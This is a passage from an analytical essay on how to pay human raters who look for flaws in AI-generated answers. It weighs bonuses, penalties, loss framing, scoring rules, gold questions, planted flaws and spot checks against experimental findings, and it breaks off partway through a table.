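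This is probably the paper's most useful result for someone who pays raters. When the target is fixed and visible, raters can see the minimum they need to find. When it depends on how many flaws other raters find, they are unsure when to stop, and the payer doesn't need to know how many flaws there are. However, this requires several people to review the same answers, and it could fail if they all skim.

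### When effort doesn't help

The bonus made no significant difference in two other tasks. In one, 220 workers transcribed handwriting, and those without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right. In the other, 400 workers transcribed short clips of heavily accented speech. Those without a bonus got only 75.4% right, which left room to improve, but a bonus didn't help workers make out the words.

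Workers who took longer did no better in either of these tasks, but in proofreading each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend running a small pilot at fixed pay before offering a bonus, to see whether people who spend more time do better work. The pilot can also help estimate roughly how large the bonus should be. If a proofreader's time is worth $6 an hour, the rate the researchers aimed for, a minute costs ten cents, so a bonus per typo would have to exceed about 24 cents to make the extra time worthwhile. This assumes that the extra time caused the extra finds, which the pilot can't establish, because more motivated workers may both take longer and proofread better.

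AI review probably includes work of both kinds. Any patient programmer may find a wrong variable name by reading a program line by line, but patience may not be enough to find a subtle error in a proof, as with the accented speech.

### Base pay and the size of the bonus

An experiment published in 2022 tested many combinations of base pay and bonus. The researchers recruited 500 Mechanical Turk workers, half from the United States and half from India, and invited them to find ten typos in a 500-word news excerpt. Workers earned base pay for finding at least 25% of the typos and a bonus for finding at least 75%. For each worker, the researchers drew both amounts at random between 10 cents and $1. They used the 346 submissions they received to estimate what share of workers would earn the bonus under different schemes.

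| Workers | Base pay | Share earning a 10-cent bonus | Share earning a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $0.10 | 21% | 36% |
| United States | $1.00 | 34% | 37% |
| India | $0.10 | 9% | 17% |
| India | $1.00 | 18% | 22% |

A larger bonus added little when base pay was high because the base pay here was itself a reward for finding typos. In the researchers' model, going from the least to the most effort raised an American worker's chance of earning base pay from 54% to 80%. With base pay at $1, that increase was worth 26 cents, more than the 20 cents the model assumed for the cost of the effort. A base payment that raters get whether or not they find anything wouldn't give them this reason to try, so it wouldn't reduce the need for a flaw bonus in the same way.

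The gains also leveled off early. In the model, an American worker had only a 37% chance of finding enough typos for the bonus, even at the highest level of effort. The researchers tested six of the model's recommended schemes on new workers, three of them on Indian workers. The share of Indian workers who earned the bonus stayed between 11% and 13%, even though the largest budget was three times the smallest.

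Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the bonus for reaching the 75% target. Adding a five-cent bonus to the 50-cent payment had no effect. Across the amounts they tried, each additional dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found, but most of the improvement came before the bonus reached its highest level.

Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of the bonus had no effect. Their Mechanical Turk workers looked for five differences between two pictures, then did the same with a second pair. Base pay was one cent per pair, and the bonus for finding all five was 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. When the bonus was the same for both pairs, workers offered 32 cents spent no more time and found no more differences than workers offered 4 cents.

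Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest of these bonuses was four times the base pay, and that there was no group without a bonus. Four cents may already have been enough to get people to try. If so, the experiments agree that a bonus has to be large enough for workers to notice, and that raising it beyond some point has little effect.

Workers did respond when the bonus changed between the two pairs. Those whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents spent about a minute and a half longer on the second pair than workers who stayed at 4 cents, and found 0.3 more differences. Those whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents found 0.62 fewer differences than workers who stayed at 4 cents. Yin and colleagues attribute this to anchoring on the first bonus. A payer unsure what to offer should probably start low, since raters may resent a cut more than they would have minded a modest bonus from the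 start.

All of these experiments were more favourable to the bonus than AI review is. Every article contained typos, usually one every few lines, so a proofreader who kept reading soon found one. Someone who reviews AI answers may read for an hour and find nothing. The break-even formula treats an hour of reading for a small chance of $50 as equivalent to steady small rewards with the same average, but people may well value them differently.

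### Price lists in use

ERROR, a programme based at the University of Bern, pays experts to look for mistakes in highly cited scientific papers, mainly in psychology. Its organisers copied the idea from bug bounties, which technology companies pay to people who report security holes in their software. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, reviewers earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that rises with the seriousness of the errors. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* reports a minimum payment of $285, for a reviewer who finds nothing, and a bonus of $2,835 for a review that leads to a recommendation to retract the paper.

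ERROR gives reviewers base pay plus a bonus that rises with the severity of the errors they find. The base pay is sensible because a sound paper takes as long to check as a bad one. Even the top bonus would add at most 50 francs to a reviewer's expected pay per paper if one paper in 50 deserved retraction. ERROR could hardly afford to pay that bonus often, since its funding of 250,000 francs for 100 papers comes to 2,500 francs per paper, which also has to cover payments to authors.

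Authors get 250 francs for sharing their data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. This gives them a reason to cooperate, but also a small financial interest in disputing serious errors. By August 2024, authors had agreed to a review for only 17 of the 134 selected papers. If the authors who agree are those with the least to hide, reviewers will find fewer errors than they would in a random selection, and their bonus for finding errors will give them less reason to look.

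The first published review found only minor errors. Jan Wessel, the paper's author, then ran a simulation that estimated a 96% chance of at least one more undetected error in his data set. A rater who earns bonuses for finding flaws faces the same uncertainty about when to stop, and the bonus makes continuing worthwhile only while another find seems likely enough. Elson, Hussey and colleagues write in *ERЯOR* that one of the programme's goals is to estimate whether the benefits of paying people to find errors exceed the costs.

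Ruben Arslan, who leads ERROR with Malte Elson and Ian Hussey, also offers bounties on his own papers. For trivial flaws such as a typo or a missing citation, his *Bug Bounty Program* offers a beer if he and the finder ever meet. A coding error that changes a number in the supplement earns €10. He promises to pay within about two months or explain why the reported problem was not a bug. He therefore both judges the reports and pays for them, which is tolerable for €10 but would be a serious weakness if a rater's income depended on his decisions.

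Rewards are much larger in software security, where Google's Vulnerability Rewards Program pays according to a bug's impact. But Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) observe in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that little is known about how rewards affect what bounty programmes produce, so a long list of set rewards is weak evidence that the amounts are right.

*GPQA*, a set of graduate-level questions for testing AI models, used bonuses to encourage questions that experts in the subject could answer and other people couldn't, even with access to the web. A writer earned $10 per question, $20 for each of the two experts who answered correctly, $15 for each of the three non-experts who answered incorrectly, and $30 more if both experts were right and at least two non-experts were wrong. A question could therefore earn its writer from $10 to $125. An ambiguous question would tend to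 divide the experts and reduce the writer's pay, so the writer had a reason to find its flaws before anyone else did.

The experts who tested the questions earned $10 each plus $10 for a correct answer. A drawback of this accuracy bonus is that an expert who thinks the writer's answer is wrong may lose $10 by saying so. The first expert could also earn a bonus if their feedback made the question more objective or more difficult, and a second expert then tried the revised version. The feedback bonus rewards criticism for the improvement it leads to, so an expert earns nothing extra for a trivial objection if the revised question works no better than the original, and one good criticism can be worth more than several small ones.

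## Penalties for missed flaws and for false reports

A flaw bonus on its own rewards raters for reporting almost every doubt. A penalty for false reports makes raters more selective, and a penalty for missed flaws makes them less selective. The sizes of the bonus and the two penalties determine how likely a flaw has to be before a rater can expect to earn more by reporting it than by leaving it out.

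### The reporting threshold

Suppose a rater has read an answer and thinks it contains a flaw with probability *p*. The rater earns *B* for catching a flaw and *R* for correctly passing a sound answer, and loses *M* for a miss and *F* for a false report. On average, the two choices pay:

report a flaw: *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

report nothing: (1 − *p*) × *R* − *p* × *M*

Reporting pays more if *p* × (*B* + *M*) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (*F* + *R*), which is the same as

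*p* > (*F* + *R*) ÷ (*F* + *R* + *B* + *M*)

| Pay scheme | The rater reports if the probability of a flaw is above |
|---|---|
| $50 per catch | 0% |
| $50 per catch, −$10 per false report | 17% |
| $50 per catch, −$10 per false report, −$50 per miss | 9% |
| The same, plus $10 for each sound answer passed | 17% |
| Equal bonus for every correct judgement, no penalties | 50% |

A reward for passing sound answers raises the threshold for reporting a flaw, just as a penalty for false reports does, because a rater who makes a false report doesn't get the reward.

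The last row is an ordinary accuracy bonus. Under it, a rater who thinks a flaw is 40% likely earns more on average by not reporting it, which is a problem if the flaw would be dangerous. A payer who loses $500 from a missed flaw and $10 from investigating a false report would want raters to report any flaw they think is more than 2% likely.

The effect of a penalty for misses also depends on how often the payer discovers them. If the payer discovers one miss in five, a $50 penalty becomes an expected penalty of $10 per miss, and the threshold in the third row rises from 9% to 14%.

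### Moving the threshold and looking harder

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates a person's willingness to say yes from their ability to tell the two cases apart. Reading an answer gives the rater some evidence that it has a flaw. Flawed answers give more evidence on average, but some sound answers look suspicious and some flawed ones look fine. The rater's sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average evidence from flawed answers and from sound ones, in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence above which the rater reports a flaw.

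If *f* is the share of answers with a flaw, a rater who wants the most money should report when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed answer as from a sound one, where

β = ((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × ((*F* + *R*) ÷ (*B* + *M*))

β is the reporting threshold applied to the evidence from the answer alone, before the rater allows for how common flaws are. If 10% of answers have flaws, and raters get a $50 bonus for each flaw they find and a $10 penalty for each false report, β is 9 × 0.2, or 1.8. Adding a $50 penalty for each miss halves β to 0.9.

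In the running example, raters never make false reports. The next table allows for false reports and shows what a rater would report, on average, in a batch of 100 answers with ten flaws, assuming that the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for sound and flawed answers.

| Pay scheme | *d*′ | Flaws caught | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 per catch | 1.5 | 10 | 90 |
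| $50 per catch, −$10 per false report | 1.5 | 6.4 | 11.4 |
| The same, −$50 per miss | 1.5 | 7.9 | 22.3 |
| $50 per catch, −$10 per false report | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.2 |

The penalty for misses adds 1.5 catches and about 11 false reports, although the rater reads no more carefully. Better reading, in the last row, adds two catches and removes five false reports. A payer who sees the catch rate rise after introducing a penalty should therefore check whether false reports rose too before concluding that raters are working harder.

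The penalty does make working harder more attractive, though. Raising *d*′ from 1.5 to 2.5 earns this rater about $155 more per batch without the penalty for misses and about $229 more with it.

### Why people miss rare flaws

Under the formula for β, if the share of flawed answers falls from 50% to 1% and the payoffs stay the same, the rater should demand evidence 99 times as strong before reporting a flaw. A rater who only wants to be right as often as possible will do the same, and so will miss more of the flaws.

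People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects, much like an X-ray of a suitcase. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

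A change in the criterion seems to explain most of this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations toward saying that nothing was there, but their sensitivity didn't change reliably. The size of the shift may be an overestimate, since smaller studies reported larger shifts and usable data were available for fewer than half of the comparisons identified.

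The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback mostly confirms correct "nothing there" answers, which reinforces the habit of giving them. Telling raters after each answer whether they were right might have the same effect. In some classification tasks without feedback, however, people widened their idea of the target as real targets became rarer. A rater who did that would start reporting trivial things as flaws.

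When targets are rare, people also give up searching sooner because they expect to find nothing, and their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays and concluded that inattention was the main cause of the misses. This conflicts somewhat with the evidence that sensitivity stays the same. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, because someone who isn't looking reports nothing whether or not a target is there, and this partly shows up in the statistics as a stricter criterion.

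The effect is hard to remove. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and that this also raised false alarms.

Changing the task may do more. In the experiments in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to point out the item most like the target in every display, whether or not they thought a target was present. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect in three groups of about 40 adults. A payer could ask raters to name the most doubtful line in every answer, including answers they pass.

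### Paying people to find rare targets

If flaws become rarer, the payer can in theory offset this by increasing *B* or *M* until β returns to its old value. *Homo economicus in visual search* (Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona, 2009) tested this by asking people to detect a familiar object in a cluttered scene. Participants earned money for correctly reporting that the object was present or absent, and lost money for misses and false alarms. The researchers varied how often the object appeared and how much money a detection earned or a miss lost. People detected a smaller share of the objects when they were rare, but larger rewards for detection raised that share again. A model that assumed people maximise their expected reward predicted the detection rate in every condition.

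This result is less certain than it sounds. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Reward delays quitting in visual search*, point out that rewards had no stable effect on detection in the first experiment, and that a clear effect appeared only in the second, where participants competed for the highest payoff. Each scene was also visible for only 50 milliseconds, so participants could not look longer to earn more money. The experiment is therefore evidence that pay moves the threshold, but it provides little evidence about effort.

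Kang and colleagues gave people up to three seconds to say whether one of the six bars in a display was vertical rather than tilted. The display's colour told them whether a quick, correct answer would earn ten points, worth about 1.5 US cents. Wrong answers carried no penalty.

| | Targets missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Target in 50% of displays, no reward | 18.1% | 2.9% |
| Target in 50% of displays, reward | 12.5% | 4.8% |
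| Target in 20% of displays, no reward | 22.7% | 1.5% |
| Target in 20% of displays, reward | 16.0% | 1.3% |

The upper two rows come from an experiment with 65 people, in which the reward lowered the criterion and left sensitivity unchanged. The lower two rows come from a second experiment with 33 people, who also saw blocks with more frequent targets. There the reward lowered the criterion and slightly raised sensitivity.

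In both experiments, people took about 20 milliseconds longer to give up on a rewarded display with no target, even though taking longer made them less likely to earn the reward. The researchers think people who want to do well become reluctant to stop before finding something. If so, even an accuracy bonus that pays equally for correctly reporting a flaw and correctly reporting none may make raters somewhat more willing to report flaws.

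Higher rewards probably can't fully offset people's tendency to miss rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a set of experiments from 2023, found that paying more for rare targets improved their detection, but that a target's frequency mattered more than its value. All of these tasks took seconds and needed no expertise. Reviewing a program is slower and depends more on knowledge, so the direction of these effects is a better guide for payers than their size.

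### Replacing part of the bonus with a penalty

In the running example, where the rater makes no false reports, a bonus made checking worthwhile if *f* × *g* × *B* was greater than *c*. With a penalty for misses, the condition becomes

*f* × *g* × (*B* + *M*) > *c*

The rater's incentive to catch a flaw depends only on the sum of the bonus and the penalty. Instead of a $50 bonus, the payer could offer $25 for each catch, deduct $25 for each miss and pay $2 per answer. A rater who checks the batch would catch seven flaws and miss three, earning $100 after penalties plus $200 in base pay. The $300 total equals what the rater's time is worth, compared with $350 under the $50 bonus.

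The saving depends on the payer finding every miss, and the rater still bears considerable risk. A careful rater who catches only five of the ten flaws would earn $200 for ten hours' work.

### Describing the same pay as a loss

Psychologists have long argued that people dislike losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it. Loss-framed pay is meant to use this by changing the description of a payment without changing the amount. If the payer has planted ten flaws, it can offer $5 for each one the rater catches, or promise $50 and take back $5 for each one the rater misses. A rater who catches seven gets $35 either way.

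Some experiments found large effects. In one described by IZA World of Labor, students worked at 57% of their maximum productivity under a bonus and 74% under an equivalent penalty. Economists later combined 26 experiments and found a much smaller average improvement of 0.16 standard deviations. In a few of the 26, people did work close to a rater's, grading dictations or inspecting goods in a factory.

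The average combines a gain of 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments with a gain of 0.02 in field experiments. The small studies, most of which took place in laboratories, tended to report the largest effects, which often happens when researchers don't publish disappointing results. After the economists adjusted for this, the estimated effect was zero across all the experiments and 0.02 in the laboratory ones.

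The same economists then had 268 students count the ones in grids of zeros and ones for 25 cents a grid. In one round, students earned the money as they went. In another, they received $25 in cash and gave back 25 cents for every grid short of 100. They completed an average of 29.3 grids when they earned the money as they went and 30.2 when they were paid up front. In an online experiment with 853 Mechanical Turk workers, describing the pay in these two ways made no detectable difference.

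Results from workplaces are mixed. *Toward an Understanding of the Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Bulte, List and Van Soest, 2019) reports a field experiment with 1,000 workers in Uganda, in which loss-framed pay raised output but modestly reduced the workers' welfare.

Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, found the opposite at 294 American car dealerships. The researchers randomly chose some dealerships to receive their sales bonuses in advance and return them if they missed their targets. An earlier version of the paper estimated that these dealerships sold 5% fewer vehicles, which cost $45 million in revenue over four months. In the published version, the researchers call the estimates somewhat imprecise but still find strong signs of harm. They suggest that people who fear a loss spend too much effort protecting themselves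 from it. Raters could do that by reporting every doubt if missed flaws cost them money, or by reporting only indisputable flaws if false reports do.

A payer who already deducts money for misses will probably gain little by describing the pay differently. The amount of money at stake and the chance that a miss is discovered are likely to matter more.

### Who accepts penalties and who leaves

In six experiments with workers recruited online, De Quidt (2018), in *Your Loss Is My Gain*, found no evidence that workers avoid jobs that threaten them with losses, as they should if they dislike losses. In four of the experiments, workers were more likely to accept the job when the offer described the pay in terms of penalties. De Quidt's 2014 version of the paper put the increase at 25%, with no sign that better or worse workers were the ones accepting. One possible reason for the increase is that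 a penalty contract starts with a larger sum of money.

People may feel differently about penalties once they have tried them. After the 268 students had worked under both descriptions of the pay, 66% chose to earn the money as they went for a third round, and 22% chose to start with the cash and give some back. Almost all the benefit of loss framing came from the 22%, who completed about 3.5 more grids under it. They were slower than the others when they earned the money as they went, and the penalty only brought them up to the others' level. Using penalties for everyone would therefore speed up mainly this minority, while most workers would prefer to earn the money as they go.

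These experiments kept the money the same. Real penalties also lower what raters earn, especially those who miss the most. In the signal detection example, the $50 penalty for misses reduces the expected bonus from $361 to $300 for the more sensitive rater and from $206 to $71 for the less sensitive one. The weaker rater has more reason to quit, which may suit the payer. But this only works if raters know how good they are, and the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were overconfident about their judgements. Some weak raters would stay and lose money, while careful raters who doubt themselves might leave.

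### Rejected work

Refusing to pay for a piece of work is a penalty equal to the whole fee. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, the threat of it seems to have made proofreaders work harder, but the researchers had inserted the typos themselves and knew where they were. Rejection is much riskier for a payer who can't easily tell whether a reported flaw is real. Suppose a rater earns $3 per answer, the payer rejects work if it can't confirm a reported flaw, and nobody ever discovers the misses. Then *F* is $3 and the other amounts are zero, so the threshold is 100%. The rater should report a flaw only if it is certain to be real and certain to convince the payer, so subtle flaws would be the first left out.

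A payer who rejects work only after discovering a missed flaw encourages false reports, because a rater can avoid all risk of rejection by flagging every answer. When raters never learn why their work was rejected, as happened to the biologist in World Journal's article, it is hard to predict whether they will flag more answers or fewer.

### What the law allows

The law often restricts deductions from employees' pay for poor work. In the United States, federal law allows them only if the remaining pay meets the minimum wage and the employee receives any overtime due in full. Some states are stricter. California generally doesn't let employers charge workers for ordinary mistakes, and New York permits few deductions beyond those that the law requires or that benefit the employee. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 allows a deduction if the contract provides for it or if the worker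 agreed to it in writing beforehand. French law forbids employers to fine their employees.

Many raters are independent contractors, and most of these rules don't cover them. Their contract mainly determines what they can lose, and it may say that the client pays only for work that meets a certain standard. Some limits still apply; English courts, for instance, can refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest in getting the work done.

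A payer can often avoid deductions by paying less up front and more for success. A scheme that deducts $25 for missing a planted flaw and adds $25 for catching it gives the same incentive as one that pays $50 for the catch and nothing for the miss. Withholding an unearned bonus is usually easier to defend legally than taking back wages. For employees, the minimum wage limits how far the payer can cut the base pay.

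### Paying for an honest probability

When raters can only answer yes or no, the pay scheme determines how sure they must be before reporting a flaw. The payer could instead ask for the probability of a flaw and choose the threshold itself, but raters then need a reason to state the probability they really believe. A proper scoring rule gives them one by using a payment formula under which an honest probability earns the most on average.

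The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If the rater states a probability *q*, the payment is

*K* × (1 − (*x* − *q*)²)

where *x* is 1 if the answer turns out to have a flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and *K* is the largest possible payment. If the rater really believes that the probability is *p*, the expected payment works out as

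*K* × (1 − *p* × (1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²)

The rater controls only the last term. It is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so any exaggeration or understatement reduces the expected payment.

Take a rater who believes a flaw is 30% likely, with *K* at $10.

| Probability stated | Payment if there is a flaw | Payment if there is none | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00 | $10.00 | $7.00 |
| 30% | $5.10 | $9.10 | $7.90 |
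| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $3.00 |

The payer now learns that there is a 30% chance of a flaw. Under an accuracy bonus, the rater would have reported nothing and the payer would not have learned this. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues used a coarse version of this idea, with payments based on confidence.

The table also shows a weakness. Stating 50% costs a rater only 40 cents on average and removes all the risk, so cautious raters will tend to move their answers toward 50%.

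It also costs less to get raters to report honestly than to get them to check the answers. In the batch with ten flaws, with *K* at $10, a rater who skims and states honest probabilities would earn an average of $9.27 per answer, while a rater who checks would earn $9.71. The extra 44 cents doesn't cover the $2.50 that checking costs. *K* would have to rise to about $56 to cover it.

The payer can subtract a fixed amount from every payment without changing the rater's incentive to be honest. To bring average pay for a careful rater down to $3 per answer, it could offer $4.63 and deduct $56 × (*x* − *q*)². But a careful rater who finds nothing should still state a probability of about 3%, and if that answer later turns out to have a flaw, the rater loses about $48. Few people would accept such a large penalty for a miss on a $3 job.

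Capped hourly pay makes the rule more practical. If a rater's alternative to checking is to sit idle on paid time, the reward has to outweigh only about 25 cents' worth of effort, as in the earlier example, and *K* can fall to $5.60. This assumes the payer eventually learns the truth about every answer. If the payer learns the truth about only one answer in ten, and raters can't tell which one, *K* has to be ten times larger, which brings it back to $56.

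## How a reported flaw is confirmed and a missed one discovered

To pay raters based on catches, misses and false reports, someone must find out which occurred. Checking a report is fairly easy, but the payer can discover a miss only by knowing about the flaw beforehand or having someone search the answer again.

| Check | Shows false reports? | Shows misses? | Main cost | How raters get round it |
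|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Yes, on sound answers | Yes, on flawed answers | Establishing the right judgement | Recognise repeated items and warn each other |
| Planted flaws | No | Yes | Writing believable flaws | Learn the planter's habits |
| Expert spot checks | Yes | Those the expert finds | The expert's time | Work carefully only on items likely to be checked |
| Second rater | Yes, if someone settles disagreements | Those the second rater finds | A second full review | Agree on answers beforehand |
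| Repeated items | No | No, only inconsistency | Rating some items twice | Remember the earlier answer or follow a fixed rule |
| AI judge | Yes, with errors | Only where the flaw is already known | Little per item | Write whatever the judge finds convincing |

### Gold questions and planted flaws

A gold set needs sound answers as well as flawed ones, since a rater who flags everything would get a perfect score on a set where every answer has a flaw. With planted flaws, the payer learns only whether the rater caught them. If the rater reports something else in the same answer, someone still has to judge that report, because the answer may have had a flaw before one was planted.

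Suppose a believable flaw takes ten minutes to write, which costs $5 at the running example's wage, and each rater's time on the item costs $3. A set of 20 items then costs $100 to write and $60 for each rater who takes it. Reusing the set spreads the $100 over more raters but gives them more chances to recognise it.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* points out that workers notice and flag gold questions that keep coming back. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in that lets workers pool what they have seen and infer which items are probably gold. The plug-in relies on gold sets being small, and it still works when the payer randomises the items or generates them by program. In their experiments, workers spent more time on the suspected gold without neglecting the rest, so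 overall quality rose. A payer shouldn't count on that improvement, because a rater who knows an answer is not gold can save $2.50 by skimming it.

One remedy is to keep replacing the gold items. Google's patent application *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes a system that picks gold items from workers' own responses, drops those that are old or prove too subjective, and estimates what share of the work should be gold. Another remedy is to test workers openly. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports doing this in tasks such as marking objects in pictures. Testing at the start and then regularly maintained quality better than either alone, and warnings and bonuses tied to the results improved it further. Visible gold trains and reminds workers, but it can't show how raters work when they think they aren't being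 checked.

The payer also has to decide whether a report matches the planted flaw. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI models on errors inserted into scientific papers, uses a model to compare each reported passage with the known error and counts the attempt as a success if any passage matches. That rule would be too generous for paid raters, who could list several suspicions per answer and be paid if any one of them matched.

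### A test with 20 planted flaws

Suppose 20 of the 100 answers in a batch contain a planted flaw, and the rater earns a bonus for catching at least 12. A careful rater catches each flaw with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. The chance of catching exactly *k* is

C(20, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flaws out of 20. Adding this up from 0 to 11 gives 11.3%. The careful rater therefore loses the bonus in about one batch in nine, through bad luck alone. A rater who skims and catches 20% reaches 12 about once in 10,000 batches.

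| Flaws needed for the bonus | Careful rater (70%) fails | Half-careful rater (50%) passes | Skimmer (20%) passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 87% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 75% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 59% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 11.3% | 25% | 0.01% |
| 14 | 39.2% | 6% | less than 0.001% |

A threshold of 9 gives careful raters a reason to be less careful, even though it looks fairest to them. It would be close to ideal if raters could only skim or check properly, but they can also read for three or four minutes. Suppose each minute beyond a skim adds ten percentage points to the catch rate, and the bonus is $350 for the batch. With a threshold of 9, a rater who wants to earn the most money would spend 4.8 minutes per answer, catch about 58% of the flaws and still earn the bonus 92% of the time. With a threshold of 12, the same rater would spend 6.3 minutes per answer and catch about 73%.

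A strict threshold is tolerable if a rater who fails loses only one bonus, but much worse if failing is grounds for dismissal. A rater who consistently catches 70% of flaws has a 51% chance of missing the 12-flaw threshold at least once in six batches. Judging two batches together, with a threshold of 24 flaws out of 40, reduces the chance of failing each test to 6.3%.

The payer can also avoid an all-or-nothing cutoff by paying for each planted flaw a rater catches. At $25 per flaw, a careful rater earns $350 on average, and an unlucky one who catches only 11 gets $275 rather than nothing. Careful checking catches ten more planted flaws than skimming, and the additional $250 is just enough to cover the extra time.

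### Why more gold questions help slowly

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse how raters adapt to such tests. In their model, a company pays an annotator a base salary plus a bonus for passing a test on *n* golden questions (their name for gold questions). The annotator knows the rule and chooses a level of commitment θ to maximise the value of the pay minus the effort:

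*G*(pay) − *E*(θ)

*G* rises more slowly as pay grows, so the annotator is averse to risk. *E* rises with commitment. The company gains μ(θ) from the quality of the data and loses what it pays. It would like to choose θ itself, but it sees only the *n* answers and must estimate θ from them.

Unlike the subject of an ordinary statistical test, an annotator can react to the test. If an annotator's commitment were fixed safely above the pass mark, the chance of a wrong result would shrink exponentially as *n* grew. But an annotator who is almost certain to pass can work a little less and still be almost certain to pass, so commitment moves closer to the pass mark as the test becomes more accurate. To keep commitment at the level it wants, the company has to raise the mark closer to that level, and people near the mark sometimes fail.

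Liu and colleagues prove that, under the best such test, the variance of the result falls only on the order of 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of golden questions. The company's loss compared with seeing commitment directly shrinks at least that fast. Ignoring constants, going from 20 golden questions to 80 divides 1/√(*n* log *n*) by about 2.4.

*How Humans Help LLMs*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, derived this rate for pass-or-fail checks with a bonus for passing at least *k* of *n*. It also analysed linear pay, which is proportional to the share of checks the annotator passes. The company's loss then falls on the order of 1/*n*, so four times as many checks divide it by four, and no other contract achieves a better rate. This favours paying $25 for each planted flaw found over a $350 bonus at a threshold. According to the golden-question paper, however, linear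 pay gives the company less definite control over how committed the annotator chooses to be.

Risk aversion matters a great deal. A risk-neutral annotator cares only about average pay, so in theory a single check with high enough stakes would work.

### Choosing the golden questions

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for golden questions from their theory. A golden question should have a certain answer, because if careful annotators split evenly on it, the payer can't distinguish them from annotators who guess. It should also look like the ordinary items, so that annotators treat it the same way. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred questions. To select candidates, they use a reward model and keep the pairs of answers for which it predicts human preference most confidently. On most of six preference datasets, the most confident tenth of the model's predictions matched the human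 choice more than 90% of the time. Human experts can then remove unsuitable candidates.

An experiment tested the criteria with 90 people recruited on Prolific, who picked the safer of two responses in nine tasks. Two of the nine were golden, and answering both correctly earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the golden tasks were ordinary-looking questions selected by the reward model. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys.

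| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven: people who got both golden questions right | People who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better. But the sample was small, and because each of the seven questions is worth 14 points, the two gaps between good and poor annotators differ by less than a third of a question per person. The researchers suggest that real golden questions may also encourage care, but the experiment can't show that because everyone was offered the bonus.

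The flaws a payer is most certain about are often obvious enough for a skimmer to catch, so a set built only from them would mostly test whether the rater is paying attention at all. The payer needs planted flaws that take careful reading to find but that nobody could dispute once pointed out, such as a wrong sign in the middle of a derivation.

### Spot checks and the size of a penalty

A random spot check uses unaltered answers, so it can reveal the flaws that actually occur, but those flaws are rare. In the running example, a careful rater passes 93 answers, of which 3 are flawed, and a skimmer passes 98, of which 8 are flawed. If an expert who also catches 70% of flaws re-reads ten of the passed answers, the expert will find no flaws 79% of the time for the careful rater and 54% of the time for the skimmer. A spot check of ten answers that finds no flaws is therefore poor evidence of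 careful work.

A further problem with comparison tasks is that people legitimately prefer different answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully attentive annotator from one who guesses on some items. Even with the best possible test, the number was between 100 and 500 on three of four preference datasets. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, an expert would have to inspect several hundred every week. The company might as well hire experts to do the labelling, although it would then need a way to assess them too.

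If the payer checks only a share *s* of the answers, a penalty *M* for a miss costs the rater only *s* × *M* on average. To keep the incentive the same, the penalty has to be

*M* = (penalty needed if the payer checked everything) ÷ *s*

In the running example, a payer who relies on penalties alone and discovers every miss needs a $50 penalty for each. The table assumes that the careful rater passes exactly three flawed answers, re-reading an answer costs $3, and the reviewer never overlooks a flaw.

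| Share of passed answers checked | Cost of the checks | Penalty per discovered miss | Chance that the careful rater pays at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $279 | $50 | 100% |
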